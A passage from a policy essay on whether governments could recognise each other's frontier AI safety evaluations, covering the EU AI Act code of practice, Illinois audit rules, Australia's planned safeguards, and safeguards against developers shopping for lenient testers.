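Even if two institutes' results agree perfectly, the test may not measure the danger. Both could accurately measure a model's score as 64 on multiple-choice questions about hacking, while the danger depends on whether the model can work through a bank's computer network for several hours without getting stuck. In its guidance, the Network advises evaluators to explain how their tasks relate to real use.

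### What present law accepts

Present laws leave some room for foreign test data and assessments, but very little for foreign decisions.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, and can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it has complied. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires developers that sign the code to complete a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the market, but they need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

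The code also requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match the abilities of likely attackers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers must also show that their results are reproducible and hold outside the test. Independent outside evaluators must assess the model too, unless the developer has shown that it is about as safe as an earlier model or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Charnock and colleagues note that the code requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators but doesn't specify what this means.

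A British evaluation could probably count towards these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the conditions for outside evaluators, which concern expertise, security and confidentiality, not nationality. A developer could therefore submit the British institute's data and assessment as part of its evidence. The EU's AI Office would not have to agree with the assessment and could still evaluate the model itself. The code also lets developers rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so foreign tests would be easier to use if the Network's methods became such a standard. That could take a long time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes standard-setting as slow, with committees typically revising standards every five years.

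The AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as some facial recognition systems, provide more clearly for foreign testers. The European Commission's *Article 39* says that assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of the EU's own certifiers if they meet the Act's requirements. *Recital 127* encourages the Commission to negotiate mutual recognition agreements for this purpose. A foreign body would apply EU rules, so the EU would not be accepting another country's view of acceptable risk. These provisions don't cover general-purpose models, but an agreement on those models could follow the same pattern.

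Illinois has taken a different approach by requiring audits of large AI developers. Its law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers the company and does not test its models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law.

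A British evaluation could not replace the audit, which checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. If the developer had promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor would check whether it had done so. A British report could be evidence that a test took place. When the developer publishes its report on a new model, it must also describe how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer could include the British institute's work there, but that would not mean Illinois had accepted the institute's conclusions.

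Australia may have the best opportunity to write recognition of foreign evaluations into law from the start. In November 2026 its government announced compulsory safeguards for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that developers would have to permit independent evaluations and that a new regulator would work with the Australian institute. The government has not set a date for the legislation or announced whether foreign evaluations would count. The Australian institute had no early access to Mythos, so accepting British tests would be a practical way to start.

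### Conditions for a recognition agreement

Governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable, as drug regulators did with lecanemab. They also set different legal thresholds for which models need scrutiny. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but below Illinois's. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that common safety thresholds are best suited to like-minded countries.

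An agreement can avoid most of this problem by covering test results but not safety thresholds, as the OECD's system does for chemical safety data. The tester would report the model's success rate, the uncertainty in that rate and the result for each type of task, but would not declare the model safe. A government with no specialists could also ask for the tester's assessment, or adopt the threshold of a country whose judgement it trusts.

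Another objection is that models change after testing. A developer might retrain the model, connect it to new tools or weaken a safeguard, which might make the old result misleading. Attackers also find better ways to use a model that hasn't changed. The agreement should therefore limit each result to one version and set an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test. The developer would have to report important changes, which would suspend recognition until the tester had checked the new version. The EU's code already requires developers to define similar trigger points for lighter tests, such as a change in who can use the model or in the computing power it uses to answer.

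A quick check after a small update could reuse a small sample of the original tasks, but it would reveal only large changes. A major update needs a full test.

Developers may also choose the most lenient tester. Suppose all members accept results from any of five bodies, and each body has an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If someone else picks the body, the chance of a miss is 20%. If the developer can go to all five and submit only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if every tester is honest. Competition could make this worse, because a government that wants AI companies to invest, or an institute that fears losing access to their models, has a reason to be lenient.

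*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, addresses this problem within the United States. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

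Assigning testers neutrally, as the EU does in its centralised drug procedure, is a good way to keep developers from choosing lenient ones. However, companies can stay out of the system, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Governments could strengthen the incentive to join by recognising only results from assigned testers. A developer could still hire any tester it liked, but it would have to use the common system for one test to count in ten countries.

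An international agreement could use the same method with government bodies. Members would choose a tester qualified for the risk and avoid relying solely on a body from the developer's own country. The tester would register the test before it began, and members would see every result, including those from tests the developer had abandoned. Members could also have all qualified bodies test the same open-weight model once a year. A body whose scores were repeatedly much lower than the others' would have to explain why before its results counted again. For some risks there may be only two or three qualified bodies, so registration and full disclosure probably matter more than the choice of tester.

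The full evaluation report may be secret, especially if it concerns biological weapons or an unreleased model. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to publish only non-sensitive findings, which would often leave out the evidence a partner needs to check a conclusion.

The agreement could give every member a short report with the information in the table, and let a few cleared experts from other members read the rest on the tester's premises. They could check a random sample of the transcripts. If 5% of the transcripts contained a scoring error, an expert who checked 50 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The experts would then tell the other members whether the evidence supported the conclusion, without revealing the dangerous details. If the tester's government refused to let anyone in, its partners could still use the result as a warning, but should not let it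 replace a test that their own law requires.
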